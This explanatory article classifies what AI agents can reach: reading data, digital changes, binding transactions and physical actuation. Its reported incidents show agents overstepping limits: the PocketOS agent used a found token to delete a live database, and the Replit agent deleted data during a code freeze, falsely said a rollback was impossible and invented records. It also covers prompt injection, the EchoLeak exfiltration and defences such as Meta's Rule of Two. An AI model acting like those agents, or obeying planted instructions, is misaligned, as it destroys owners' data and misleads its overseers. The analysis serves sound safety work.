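# What software agents can reach: reading information, making transactions and controlling physical equipment

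## What it means for software to reach a system

A software agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person or an organisation by operating other systems. Its *reach* is the set of systems, people and things it can observe or affect. Some agents can only look things up, while others can spend money or run machinery, and both kinds may use the same language model.

Three kinds of reach matter most. *Read access* is the ability to obtain information from a system without authority to change it. A *binding transaction* is an act, such as a purchase, payment or contract, that creates or discharges a legal obligation for a person or organisation. *Actuation* means commanding physical equipment so that it moves, heats, switches or otherwise changes the material world, with no person carrying out the command. Much of what agents do falls outside these three kinds and consists of *digital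 changes*, such as rewriting files, deleting records and sending messages.

### Agents, tools and credentials

People in computing used the word "agent" for decades without agreeing on what it meant. The programmer Simon Willison collected 211 definitions from Twitter users. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on this one: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM, or large language model, is a program that takes in text and produces text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A tool is a function the model can request by name, for example to search a database or send an email.

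Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes tool use as a loop. The developer's application sends the model the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model answers with a structured request that names one tool and fills in its inputs. Ordinary software runs the operation and passes the result back to the model, which then either requests another tool or finishes. The model only produces text and runs nothing itself, so what it can do depends entirely on the software around it.

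Software reaches another system through an *interface*, the part of the system that accepts commands. Programs normally use an application programming interface (API), which takes structured requests, while people use screens with buttons. Agents can use either, because tools now let them move a mouse pointer or control a web browser. They may therefore be able to use a system whose owner never built anything for agents.

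Most systems worth reaching also check a *credential*, the password, key or token that comes with a request, before they carry it out. Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute gives the example of ChatGPT, which can open a user's Google Drive only if the user has switched on a dedicated Drive tool, supplied a browser tool and the Google login, or supplied a tool for running code and the matching API tokens. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, calls the set of actions an agent can take in the world its *action space*, and holds that tools define it. The Drive example suggests that credentials also help define it, because a browser tool with the company's bank login can reach things that the same tool with no logins cannot.

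The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created and later gave to the Linux Foundation, is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. An MCP server is a program that uses the standard to publish a list of tools and the inputs each one takes. Any compatible agent can fetch that list and call the tools.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has become the usual way to connect an agent to other systems. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the project's own blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), part of the protocol's specification, allows a server to show different tools to different callers depending on their credentials, so two agents connected to the same server may be able to do different things. A tool named "read_report" may do more than read,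 and the specification requires applications to distrust a tool's notes about its own behaviour unless they come from a trusted server.

### A refrigerated warehouse

Suppose a company stores frozen fish in a refrigerated warehouse and has put an agent in charge of routine work. The agent can read the temperature logs, order stock, pay suppliers' invoices and change the cooling *set point*, which is the target temperature for a room. Each of these is a tool on an MCP server, and the agent calls them all in the same way, by giving the tool's name and some inputs.

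Here is a call that reads:

`{"name": "read_temperature_log", "arguments": {"room": "B", "hours": 12}}`

The server checks the agent's credential, looks up the last twelve hours of readings for room B and returns them. The readings become part of the text the model works from. Nothing in the warehouse changes, except perhaps for a new line in an access log. Any further effect depends on what the agent does with the readings and where else it can send them.

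Next, a call that orders stock:

`{"name": "place_order", "arguments": {"supplier": "Northern Fish", "item": "haddock", "kg": 2000}}`

The server forwards the order to the supplier, whose system sends back a confirmation. If the two firms have already agreed that any order from this account counts as the company's own, the company now owes the price of two tonnes of haddock, even though only records have changed so far. If the order was a mistake, deleting the company's own copy doesn't cancel the debt. The company must pay unless the supplier agrees to a cancellation. A later call to the payment tool would settle the debt, and that is also a binding transaction. A warehouse hand at Northern Fish eventually loads a lorry and a driver delivers the fish, but the order is not actuation because people carry out those steps. The delivery is within the agent's *mediated reach*, which is what it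 can affect only because a person or another system acts on its output. *Direct reach* is what it can affect through its own tools and credentials.

And a call that changes the cooling:

`{"name": "set_cooling_setpoint", "arguments": {"room": "B", "celsius": 4}}`

The server writes the number 4 into the refrigeration controller as the new target temperature. The controller is a small computer that compares the air in the room with the target and switches the compressor on or off. The room is at −20 °C, far colder than the target, so the compressor stops. The air warms and the fish eventually thaws, though nobody at the warehouse has touched anything. If someone spots the error next week, they can set the target back to −20 °C in a second and the fish will freeze again, but it will still be spoiled.

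A model reads information, makes transactions and controls equipment through calls that look much the same from its end. Each call is a line of text, and each returns a short message that the operation succeeded. The differences are all in what the receiving system does and in who or what could reverse it.

### Skill, autonomy and permission

Reach is easy to mix up with other properties of an agent, and the literature does not always keep them separate.

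Reach is different from the model's skill. A model with expert knowledge of refrigeration cannot cool a room without a tool for changing the set-point, though a simple thermostat can. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that studies how AI systems might escape human control, makes a similar distinction. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) separates an AI system's capabilities from its affordances, which are the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that its surroundings offer. For example, a system that can write a good email cannot send it without access to a mail service. The playbook separates the two because researchers do not agree on which capabilities are dangerous, or at what level, whereas anyone who deploys an agent can go through its affordances and ask whether the task needs each of them.

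*Autonomy* is how far an agent acts without human direction or approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) illustrates how it differs from reach. The paper describes one imaginary agent at five levels of autonomy. At each level the agent has the same model and tools, runs on an ordinary computer with a browser and a terminal, and gets the same request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The user directs the work at the lowest level, collaborates, advises or approves at the three middle levels, and only watches at the highest. The agent can reach the same files and websites at every level.

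The warehouse agent could likewise place orders freely or wait for a manager to approve each one. Requiring approval lowers its autonomy, but the agent still has the ordering tool and the supplier account. Approval may give less protection when requests are frequent, since Anthropic reports that users who face dozens of them sometimes stop paying attention. The MCP specification recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, but leaves each application to arrange this, so a reader can learn very little about an agent's autonomy from a list of its tools.

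Measures of autonomy often mix it with capability or reach. According to the review *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy rely on benchmarks of capability. Some governance schemes combine autonomy with reach instead. *Separating Capability from Permission*, by Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), proposes five levels of allowed autonomy for use inside ExxonMobil. As supervision decreases from one level to the next, the scope of the work widens, from a single local task up to the whole organisation. That may well describe how companies hand over responsibility, but it fits the warehouse badly. An unsupervised agent whose only tool is the set point for room B has a great deal of autonomy but very narrow reach.

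Permission is the hardest to separate from reach because it can mean either what an agent may do under its instructions or its owner's policy, or what its credentials let it do. Zheng and colleagues compare the agent to an employee who is fully able to do a job alone but must ask before starting. Stix and colleagues describe a system that can open a social media site and read the posts but has no permission to publish. They don't say which kind of permission it lacks. Publishing is outside the system's reach if the site refuses posts from its account, but within reach if the only barrier is a sentence in its instructions.

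An accident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small software company, shows why this matters. The company was using the coding agent Cursor, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, the agent hit a credential mismatch during a routine job in a test environment. It searched the company's code, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live customer database at Railway, the company's cloud host. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that this took nine seconds.

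Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Its instructions apparently ruled out destructive commands unless the user requested them, but this comes from the agent's own later output, as printed by Gizmodo, and a model's account of its own conduct is weak evidence. PocketOS had created the token only to manage web domains. Railway's API still ran the command after checking that the token was valid.

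Accounts differ on why a token for web domains could erase a database. According to the AI Incident Database, the cause was Railway's design, which gave every token for its command-line tool blanket permissions. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens that cover a single workspace or project, but concedes that the easiest way through the set-up produced a token with access to the entire account. In both accounts, the agent could do whatever the token allowed, regardless of what its owners had intended it for.

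The choice of interface also mattered. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the API deleted it immediately. Railway later recovered the data and added the same delay to API deletions.

If the warehouse agent is merely instructed to keep room B below −18 °C, a set point of 4 °C is still within its reach. A server that rejects any value above −18 °C puts it out of reach, provided the agent has no other way to the controller. Whether the agent finds another way can depend on its skill. Someone who listed the PocketOS agent's tools beforehand would have written something like "search files" and "run commands", and probably wouldn't have added "delete the customer database". A less resourceful model might never have found the token. An owner can list in advance nearly everything an agent can reach with narrow tools, but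 with general tools its reach also depends on what it manages to find.

### Risk and leverage

The warehouse agent's four tools carry different risks. A thief might learn from the log when the building is empty. A bad order costs money, and a bad set point can spoil the fish, which could make someone ill if it is sold anyway. A cautious owner might therefore want to know which kind of reach matters for which risk.

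The other question is whether the number of systems an agent connects to measures its *leverage* at all and, if not, what would. Leverage is the size of the effect the agent could bring about, after allowing for safeguards and for how systems depend on one another. Suppose the owner connects forty more temperature sensors. The agent now has more than ten times as many connections but can do hardly anything new. Suppose instead that the owner adds no connections but replaces the set-point tool's credential, which covered one building, with one that covers every warehouse the company runs. The agent's leverage has grown, because a single call can now thaw the entire stock.

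## Are reading, transacting and actuating three steps of one scale?

For the warehouse agent, reading the log changes nothing, ordering haddock costs money, and raising the set point spoils a room full of fish, so the three kinds of reach look like steps of one scale. If they were, an owner could describe any agent by its highest step, because an agent that can command equipment would also be able to make transactions and read information. Several frameworks grade AI systems in roughly this way, while others divide the same range of abilities quite differently.

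### Rival classifications

In 1978, long before language models, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer acting without consulting anyone. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) split that single scale into four, one for each function a machine can take over from a person: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. For example, a radio-controlled crane does the lifting while its operator does all the looking and deciding, and a smoke alarm detects smoke but leaves people to put out the fire.

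The warehouse agent performs all four functions when it fetches the log, detects that room B is warming, chooses a colder target and writes it to the controller. But the model doesn't separate ordering fish, paying an invoice and changing a set point, because all three count as carrying out an action. Parasuraman and colleagues developed it to help designers decide what to automate and how far, since automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it. The division into reading, transacting and actuating leaves out analysis and decision, which affect nothing outside the agent until it acts on them.

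A more recent scheme sorts the tools themselves. In January 2025, about 140 experts met at a workshop held by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They came up with seven ways to classify an agent's tools, including what a tool does, what it can access, how much harm it could cause and how easily someone can monitor it. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published that August, develops two of these.

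One is a list of functions. *Perception* tools let a model observe things, from an internal database to the physical world. *Reasoning* tools help it plan, calculate or remember. *Action* tools affect the environment directly. They include tools for logging in, operating a computer, running code, phoning people and dealing with other agents, as well as "software extensions" such as a calendar and "physical extensions" such as a robotic arm. Physical extensions correspond closely to actuation. Transactions have no separate heading. The closest item is a "wallet", listed as an example of authentication alongside logins and the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. The haddock order needs no wallet because the company buys on account, so it would presumably count as a software extension, like a calendar entry. Stein uses the same three headings and puts editing a file, sending an email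 and steering a drone under action.

NIST's other scheme is a grid that combines three levels of permission (read only, constrained write and write) with two kinds of environment (trusted and untrusted). A research agent that only reads the open web is read-only in an untrusted environment, while a coding agent that can freely edit the company's own code has write permission in a trusted one. The grid is useful for judging exposure to attack, since strangers can plant instructions on the open web. But it doesn't distinguish between the warehouse agent's more consequential calls, ordering fish and changing the set point. Both go through a narrow interface that the company has chosen, so both are constrained writes in a trusted environment.

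### The efficacy matrix

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) offers the scheme closest to a single scale from reading to physical control. It describes agents along four dimensions, one of which is *efficacy*, the ability to perceive an environment and have a causal effect on it. Efficacy depends on how much an agent can change in its environment and how much that environment matters to people.

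Their scale of impact starts with agents that can only observe. A constrained agent has minor effects, typically local and temporary. Intermediate impact means substantial and lasting change, and comprehensive impact approaches full control. The environments are of three types. A simulated environment is a bounded space that someone can often reset, such as a game. In a mediated environment the agent influences the outside world only through people who interpret its output or act on it. In a physical environment it affects tangible objects without human help. Combining the two scales gives grades from E.0 to E.5:

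| Environment | Observation only | Constrained | Intermediate | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

If the impact levels are numbered 1 to 3, from constrained to comprehensive, and the environments 1 to 3, from simulated to physical, each nonzero grade is the sum of the two numbers minus one. One step up in control therefore counts as much as one step towards the physical world, and an agent with complete command of a simulation gets the same grade, E.3, as one with a minor effect on real objects. This equal weighting is hard to defend as a measurement, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the grades heuristics to apply before deployment. They say that the weights may need adjusting and that speed, scale and reversibility could be added as dimensions.

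The warehouse agent's call for the temperature log is clearly E.0. The set-point call belongs in the physical row, but its column is debatable. Thawing one room has a local effect, which suggests E.3, but the effect is permanent, which suggests E.4. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Waymo's self-driving cars E.4.

The haddock order is hard to classify. Its delivery fits the mediated row, because people have to move the fish, and a modest order would get E.2. But the debt arises as soon as the supplier's system confirms the order, without anyone having to interpret or carry out anything. The debt also isn't simulated, and it moves no tangible object. The same problem arises with an example that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use to show why efficacy matters. They contrast an AI adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute trades worth millions of dollars. The adviser that recommends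 is plainly mediated, but none of the rows fits the one that executes.

They have a similar problem with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, when it has tools. They place it at E.3 and describe it as acting mainly through a mediated environment, but able to shape the world "more directly" through API calls. The matrix has no place for these calls, which change real systems without a human intermediary and without touching physical objects.

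### Five hard cases

Ordinary acts by software can test the definitions of reading, transacting and actuating in the same way.

An agent that deletes a database has done more than read, though it has not bought or promised anything. Its owner may later owe compensation to customers who lost data, but that obligation comes from the damage, as it would after a flood in the server room. A purchase creates an obligation directly, because the buyer agrees to pay. Only acts of this kind should count as binding transactions.

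Deletion also shows why actuation has to mean commanding equipment for an effect beyond the computers that store and process the data. Erasing a file alters electrical charges or magnetic patterns on a drive, so it literally changes the material world. If that counted as actuation, all computing would too, including reading a log, and the word would be useless.

Sending an email usually just puts a message in someone's inbox. But an email that accepts a supplier's written offer may conclude a contract, which would make it a binding transaction. The tool is the same in both cases, but the wording and the dealings between the parties differ. When an agent emails a technician to ask them to turn down the cooling, the agent itself alters only messages. The warm room is within its mediated reach because the technician makes the physical change.

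Programmers *merge* code when they add a change to the main version of a program. Merging a new layout for the monthly stock report only alters a file. But if the company's systems automatically install every merged change on the refrigeration controllers, a merge could stop the compressors, which would be actuation. Someone who sees only the merge tool can't tell whether a merge will affect physical equipment.

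An agent can also press "buy" in a sandbox, a test environment that is supposed to be cut off from live systems. Payment companies provide sandboxes so that developers can practise with invented card numbers. The button may look exactly like the real one, but pressing it only creates a test record, so nobody owes anything and there is no binding transaction.

Unlocking a door by app is a clear case of actuation, because a motor draws back the bolt. If the app instead alerts a receptionist who presses the release, the door is within mediated reach only. The kinds of reach can also overlap in one act. For example, unlocking a hire car by app moves a bolt and may also start the rental, which creates a debt.

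### Why digital change needs its own category

Unlocking the door is actuating, but the other four acts, in their ordinary forms, are not reading, transacting or actuating. An agent that could do all four would rate no higher than "reads information" on a three-step scale, even though it could wreck a company's records.

It makes sense to treat digital change as a fourth category, because correcting a mistaken digital change is very different from correcting a mistaken transaction or physical action. The owner of a deleted database can often restore it from a copy without asking anyone's permission. Cancelling a debt normally requires the creditor's agreement. Neither a backup nor an agreement can make thawed fish fit to sell. NIST and Stein instead put everything except reading and reasoning into a single class called action. That keeps the list short, but it hides how a mistake can be corrected,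 which is what an owner most needs to know after one happens.

One weakness of the category is that it is defined partly by exclusion. Another is its breadth, which runs from a corrected typing error to the loss of a hospital's records. Some digital changes are also irreversible, since nobody can make a recipient forget an email or restore a deleted file that has no copy. The damage can be serious. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, reports that an agent apparently erased the final cut of a season of a Swedish reality competition.

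A well-documented deletion from July 2025 shows what the category has to cover. Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run business-software companies, had been using Replit for nine days. The agent then deleted the live database of the application they were building. By SaaStr's account, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a *code freeze*, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters.

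The agent caused a large digital change without making a purchase or moving machinery, and the aftermath fits the remedy described above. The agent told Lemkin that a *rollback*, which returns a database to an earlier saved state, was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and it worked, according to a news report held in the AI Incident Database, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). The agent had also created a database of 4,000 fictional people, according to the same report. Invented records could be harder to correct than missing ones, because someone has to notice them first.

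SaaStr's team had assumed that the test database was separate from the live one, but Replit used a single database for both, so the agent's commands reached real records from what its users took to be a sandbox. Fortune (2025) quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, saying that such a deletion "should never be possible". Masad announced that Replit would separate the two databases automatically, improve rollbacks and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. Eleven warnings had failed to protect the live records, but separating the databases puts them out of the agent's reach. SaaStr doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

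Better models have not solved the problem. Antipov (2026), a Russian security journalist, reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 wiped a live database after mistaking it for a test copy, and that backups restored only part of the data. As at PocketOS, the agent's credentials determined what it could affect, regardless of which environment the owner or the model believed it was working in.

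### Does a higher grade include the lower ones?

Adding digital changes would give the scale four steps: reading, making digital changes, transacting and actuating. These form a single scale only if every agent capable of a later step is also capable of all the earlier ones. One way to test this is to look for agents that can do a later step but not an earlier one.

If the warehouse owner takes away the temperature log and gives the agent a credential that lets it write new set points but not fetch readings, the agent can still thaw room B but can't see that it has done so. Control engineers call this *open-loop control*, in which the controller sends commands without using measurements of the result to adjust them. A lawn sprinkler on a timer works this way, so it runs even when it is raining.

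When the server replies that a command has succeeded, this confirms only that the controller has stored a number. The agent cannot tell from the reply whether the compressor is working or the door is open. It also cannot place an order, so it can actuate equipment but cannot read conditions in the room or transact.

The ability to transact doesn't guarantee the ability to read either. An agent could hold a key that lets it pay the haddock invoice from the company's account, but have no right to view the balance or any other financial records. Bank cards already work like this, since anyone who has the details can spend money without seeing how much is left.

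The agent could learn a little by trial and error. If the bank refuses a payment of £50,000 and then accepts one of £40,000, the available funds were probably between the two. A careful owner should know that payments can leak this information, but trial and error is a poor substitute for read access. Each successful payment spends some of the money the agent is trying to measure, and the bank may have refused the larger payment for another reason, such as a fraud check.

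Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that researchers could measure an agent's impact by its *empowerment*, which is how far its actions can influence what its own sensors later pick up. The measure runs from 0 to 1, and an agent that can only observe scores close to zero because it cannot act. But an agent that acts and senses nothing must also score zero, since it has no sensor readings to influence. Empowerment measures how well an agent can steer, so it can give a score of zero to an agent that may do a great deal of damage.

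*Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025) sorts agents into read-only, write-only and read/write classes. Its example of a write-only agent manages the configuration of a firm's servers. This agent adjusts capacity to match demand and detects settings that have drifted from their intended values, and it can't do either without reading something. By "write-only", Huang seems to mean that the agent can't read sensitive application data. Agents that can't read anything are probably rare, because an agent that can't see its results is seldom much use.

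Agents that skip steps are possible, though, so the four kinds of access don't form a single scale. An owner can grant or withhold each kind separately, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations, including no access at all. A single scale allows only five of them: nothing, reading alone, reading with digital change, those two with transacting, and all four. The other eleven include an agent that can only change set points and an agent that reads the logs and controls the cooling but can't spend money. The second would be a sensible agent to install in a warehouse.

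The four kinds of reach are therefore separate dimensions. The ladder still describes the order in which cautious organisations grant access. Huang recommends such a sequence, with about a year of read-only work before an agent can make any changes. A manager who follows it will mostly see agents that gained access in that order, and could easily mistake the order of the rollout for a fact about the agents.

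Separate dimensions can still affect one another. An agent that can't see the warehouse may spoil the fish by accident, but it would struggle to pick the room with the most valuable stock. Huang similarly points out that a compromised agent with both read and write rights can read to find a weakness and write to exploit it. An agent's profile therefore has to record which combination of reach the agent has, and on which systems.

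### The objection about autonomy

Huang also objects that single scales mix what an agent may read or write with how closely people supervise it. Huang criticizes a scheme from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, that sorts AI systems into four "scopes". Scope 1 systems only read, and a person starts each task. Scope 2 systems can make changes if a person approves each one. Scope 3 systems act without approval once a person has started them, and Scope 4 systems start their own work. Moving from Scope 1 to Scope 2 adds the ability to make changes, but each later step removes supervision.

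Some agents do not fit naturally on such a scale. Huang describes one that watches a company's payments around the clock, examining millions of transactions a day and deciding for itself what to investigate. It has read-only access and cannot block a payment or alter an account, which suggests Scope 1, but its independence suggests Scope 4.

The objection is sound, and other work supports it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes an agent that runs unsupervised in the background but has only a calculator. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score autonomy separately from efficacy. They give AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, the same autonomy grade as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, but the two are two grades apart on efficacy. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from OWASP, a non-profit group that catalogues software weaknesses, lists excessive functionality, excessive permissions and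 excessive autonomy as separate root causes of damage.

The objection doesn't apply to reading, digital change, transacting and actuating as long as their definitions set no condition on supervision. The first three set none. Actuation is less clear, because its definition allows a person to approve the command but not to carry it out, and the second part sounds like a condition on autonomy. If a manager clicks "approve" and the controller then stops the compressor, the equipment has still carried out the agent's command, so this is actuation with low autonomy. If a technician turns a dial at the agent's request, a person has carried out the command, so the cooling is within mediated reach, however freely the agent was working.

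The difference between an agent that recommends a setting and one that applies it after approval can be small. A manager who copies the agent's suggested number into the control panel does little more than one who clicks "approve". But the first manager supplies a credential that the agent doesn't have, so the agent can't change the temperature while that manager is on holiday. The agent that waits for approval already has the access it needs, and can change the temperature on its own as soon as the company drops the approval step.

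Reach and autonomy are separate but related. Zheng and colleagues rate an agent's ability separately from the autonomy its owner allows, but they also set a maximum autonomy for each level of ability. An owner could reasonably do the same with reach, and let an agent read logs unsupervised while requiring approval for every new set point. That rule is only possible if the owner has recorded reach and autonomy separately.

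Huang's own proposal merges data rights and independence back into one scale. It places them on separate axes of a grid, then multiplies their values to give each cell a risk score. Read-only, write-only and read/write count as 1, 2 and 3, as do low, medium and high independence. The payment-watching agent scores 1 × 3 = 3. An agent that can read and write but needs a person's approval for its work scores 3 × 1 = 3. A company that kept only the scores could not tell these two agents apart, although Huang argued a few paragraphs earlier that agents like these pose fundamentally different risks.

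## Reading information: what access to data allows

Most schemes for grading agents rank reading lowest because an agent that can only read a system can't alter it. But a read request can still cause side effects and reveal information, as the technical standard for the web shows.

### What counts as a read

Browsers and servers communicate through HTTP, a set of rules under which every request names a *method*, such as GET to fetch a page or DELETE to remove one. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022) calls a method *safe* if the client neither requests nor expects any change on the server, so GET is safe and DELETE is not. This distinction lets developers build search engines that follow every link they find, and browsers that load pages in advance, without fear of doing damage.

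"Safe" describes what the client asks for, which may differ from what happens. Most servers log each request, and a GET request still counts as safe even if the log fills the disk and crashes the server. Clicking on an advertisement is usually a safe request too, although it charges the advertiser. Some websites have used addresses such as "page?do=delete", where fetching the address could delete something. The standard requires the site's owner to disable such actions for safe methods such as GET, because otherwise a search engine could damage the site just by following its links. A browsing agent that asks only to read could do the same, depending on how the site was built.

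Reading also sends information out. Suppose the warehouse agent checks a supplier's price by fetching an address that ends in "haddock?kg=2000&deliver=tuesday". The request changes nothing at the supplier except for a line in a log, but the supplier now knows that the company wants two tonnes of haddock by Tuesday, and might raise the price. Fielding advises against putting anything sensitive in a web address, because many servers and intermediaries record or display addresses. In June 2026 the web's standards body added a method called QUERY, which still sends the server the whole question but puts it in the body of the request instead of the address. Reschke, Snell and Bishop (2026), in *The HTTP QUERY Method*, classify it as safe and note that systems along the way are less likely to log the body than the address.

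Read access means only that an agent has no authority to change the system it reads. Reading can still have side effects, and read access doesn't limit what the agent's requests reveal or where the information goes afterwards.

### Secrecy and accuracy

Whether a read-only rule helps depends on whether the owner wants to keep data secret or keep it accurate. Computer scientists working on military systems in the 1970s wrote separate rules for these two goals.

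David Bell and Len LaPadula published the best-known model of secrecy in 1973, for computers that held documents at several levels of classification. In their model, a program may not read anything above its own level or write anything to a lower level. The second rule stops a program that has read secret files from copying them to where people without clearance can see them. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* gives the example of a person who has read top-secret material and then writes a document classified as secret. Some of the top-secret material may slip in, because people can't neatly sort what they know by classification. A language model has a similar difficulty, since it writes each output from a single body of text that mixes everything it has read in the session.

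In 1975 Ken Biba reversed this model's rules to protect accuracy, which security engineers call *integrity*. Under his rules, a program may not write to a higher level or read from a lower one, because unreliable input could corrupt its results.

A read-only rule enforces Biba's ban on writing to data of higher integrity but does little to keep data secret. Microsoft made this trade-off in Windows Vista, which gave anything downloaded through Internet Explorer a low integrity level. A malicious download could not alter most of the user's files, but it could still read and steal them.

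A read-only credential for the temperature log likewise prevents the warehouse agent from falsifying the log, but not from telling a stranger what is in it. With a credential that only allowed it to add entries, the agent could fill the log with invented temperatures but could not read it. Biba's ban on reading less trusted data matters a good deal for agents, because a language model may follow instructions in what it reads.

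### What an agent can learn

Most obviously, an agent can obtain private facts, such as salaries, home addresses and medical notes. Once someone has read this information, a company can't undo the disclosure.

An agent can also learn how an organisation works from the data it reads. A few months of invoices and emails show who approves payments, which suppliers nobody checks and when the finance manager is away. This information may not be marked confidential, but a fraudster needs it to pose convincingly as a supplier.

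Some files contain credentials, like the token that the PocketOS agent found, and being able to read these can lead to other kinds of access. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor against Google's programming tool Antigravity. A doctored web page caused the tool's agent to collect credentials and code from a user's workspace and send them to an outside site.

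Inference is harder to control, because the sensitive fact may not appear in any single record. For example, jet fuel and bootlaces aren't secret, but armed forces may keep the quantities and movements of either secret if that information could reveal a plan.

The warehouse's temperature log allows an inference of this kind. Each time someone opens the door of room B, the temperature rises briefly. Suppose a burglar wants to know whether the building is unguarded on Sunday nights, and initially puts the chance at 10%. Suppose also that a guard, if there is one, looks into room B on half of all nights, chosen at random. The log shows no rise on any of the last eight Sunday nights. An unguarded building would always produce that record, while a guarded one would produce it with a probability of (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the building is unguarded is now

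0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/256) ≈ 0.97.

One quiet Sunday would have raised it only to 18%. The stock list shows that room B holds £200,000 of prawns, and the delivery calendar shows that they will stay there until Tuesday. A burglar could combine these three records, each unremarkable on its own, to work out where to go, when to go, and why the theft is worth the trouble.

The 97% figure depends on the assumption about the guard's habits, because a guard who never checks room B on Sundays would leave the same log. The staff rota would settle the question, and an agent that can open the log may well be able to open the rota too.

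Removing names from records protects people only partly. Fielding warns that people in anonymised server logs can often be identified by matching the logs with other data. Suppose the warehouse's door log lists only badge numbers, and 40 people work there, each on about half of all days. Comparing one day of the log with the rota rules out roughly half of the candidates for a given badge. After six days, usually only one or two names would remain. An employee could do this with a spreadsheet, but an agent can do it for every badge in minutes.

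### The lethal trifecta

A burglar may be able to give the company's agent instructions, because language models follow instructions in the text they read and can't reliably distinguish the owner's instructions from a stranger's. Willison coined the term *prompt injection* for attacks that exploit this weakness. The attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or document and waits for an agent to read them.

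Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three conditions that together let an attacker steal data in this way. The agent must have access to private data. It must be exposed to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker can get in front of the model, so that the attacker can give it instructions. It must also be able to communicate externally, whether by sending an email, fetching a web address, loading an image or showing the user a link to click. A seemingly safe read of an outside website can therefore leak private data.

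A tool may meet more than one condition. An email tool gives the agent access to private messages and also lets anyone who knows the address send it messages. GitHub's MCP server, which connects agents to the code-hosting site, met all three conditions because an agent could use it to read comments that anyone can post, open private code and publish changes.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams, met all three conditions in early 2025, although it could not send email by itself. It could read an employee's messages and any file the employee could open. An outsider could give Copilot text to read just by emailing the employee, because Copilot might read that email while answering a later question.

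Researchers at the security company Aim Security showed that such an email could make Copilot send internal data to an outside server without the employee clicking on anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses the flaw. The attack got past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions, its filter for outgoing links and its list of approved sites. The data left through the software that displayed Copilot's answers, which an inventory of the assistant's own tools would probably not have included.

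Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft took five months to fix it, attempting a fix in April and finding further problems in May. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss called that a very long time for a flaw of this kind and attributed it partly to how new the problem was.

Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak to steal anything. Microsoft told Goldman that no customers were affected, and an assessment made three days after the disclosure lists exploitation as "none" in GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws. EchoLeak is good evidence that a widely used assistant could leak data without having a tool for sending it, but it doesn't show how often criminals succeed with such attacks.

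### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's warning into a rule for designers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Properties B and C are broader than Willison's conditions because they include sensitive systems and changes of state. The rule therefore also covers an attacker who wants the agent to delete files or spend money.

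Meta illustrates the rule with three hypothetical agents. A travel assistant searches the web and knows the customer's private details, so it has A and B. A person must therefore confirm each booking, and the assistant may open only web addresses supplied by trusted sources, not ones it composes itself. The limit on addresses would also stop the warehouse agent from writing its order into the address of a price page. A research assistant that browses freely and fills in forms has A and C, so it uses a browser with no saved logins. A coding agent that changes live company systems has B and C, so it reads only material from authors the company trusts.

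An agent can also switch from one pair to another. Meta allows it to browse the internet first and open internal systems later, provided it permanently loses the ability to communicate when it opens them.

The warehouse agent can read company records (B) and place orders (C). If the owner also lets it read incoming email (A), a stranger's message could make it buy fish or thaw a room. The owner could limit it to email from known suppliers, much as Meta suggests for an email assistant. That limit would fail if someone broke into a supplier's account.

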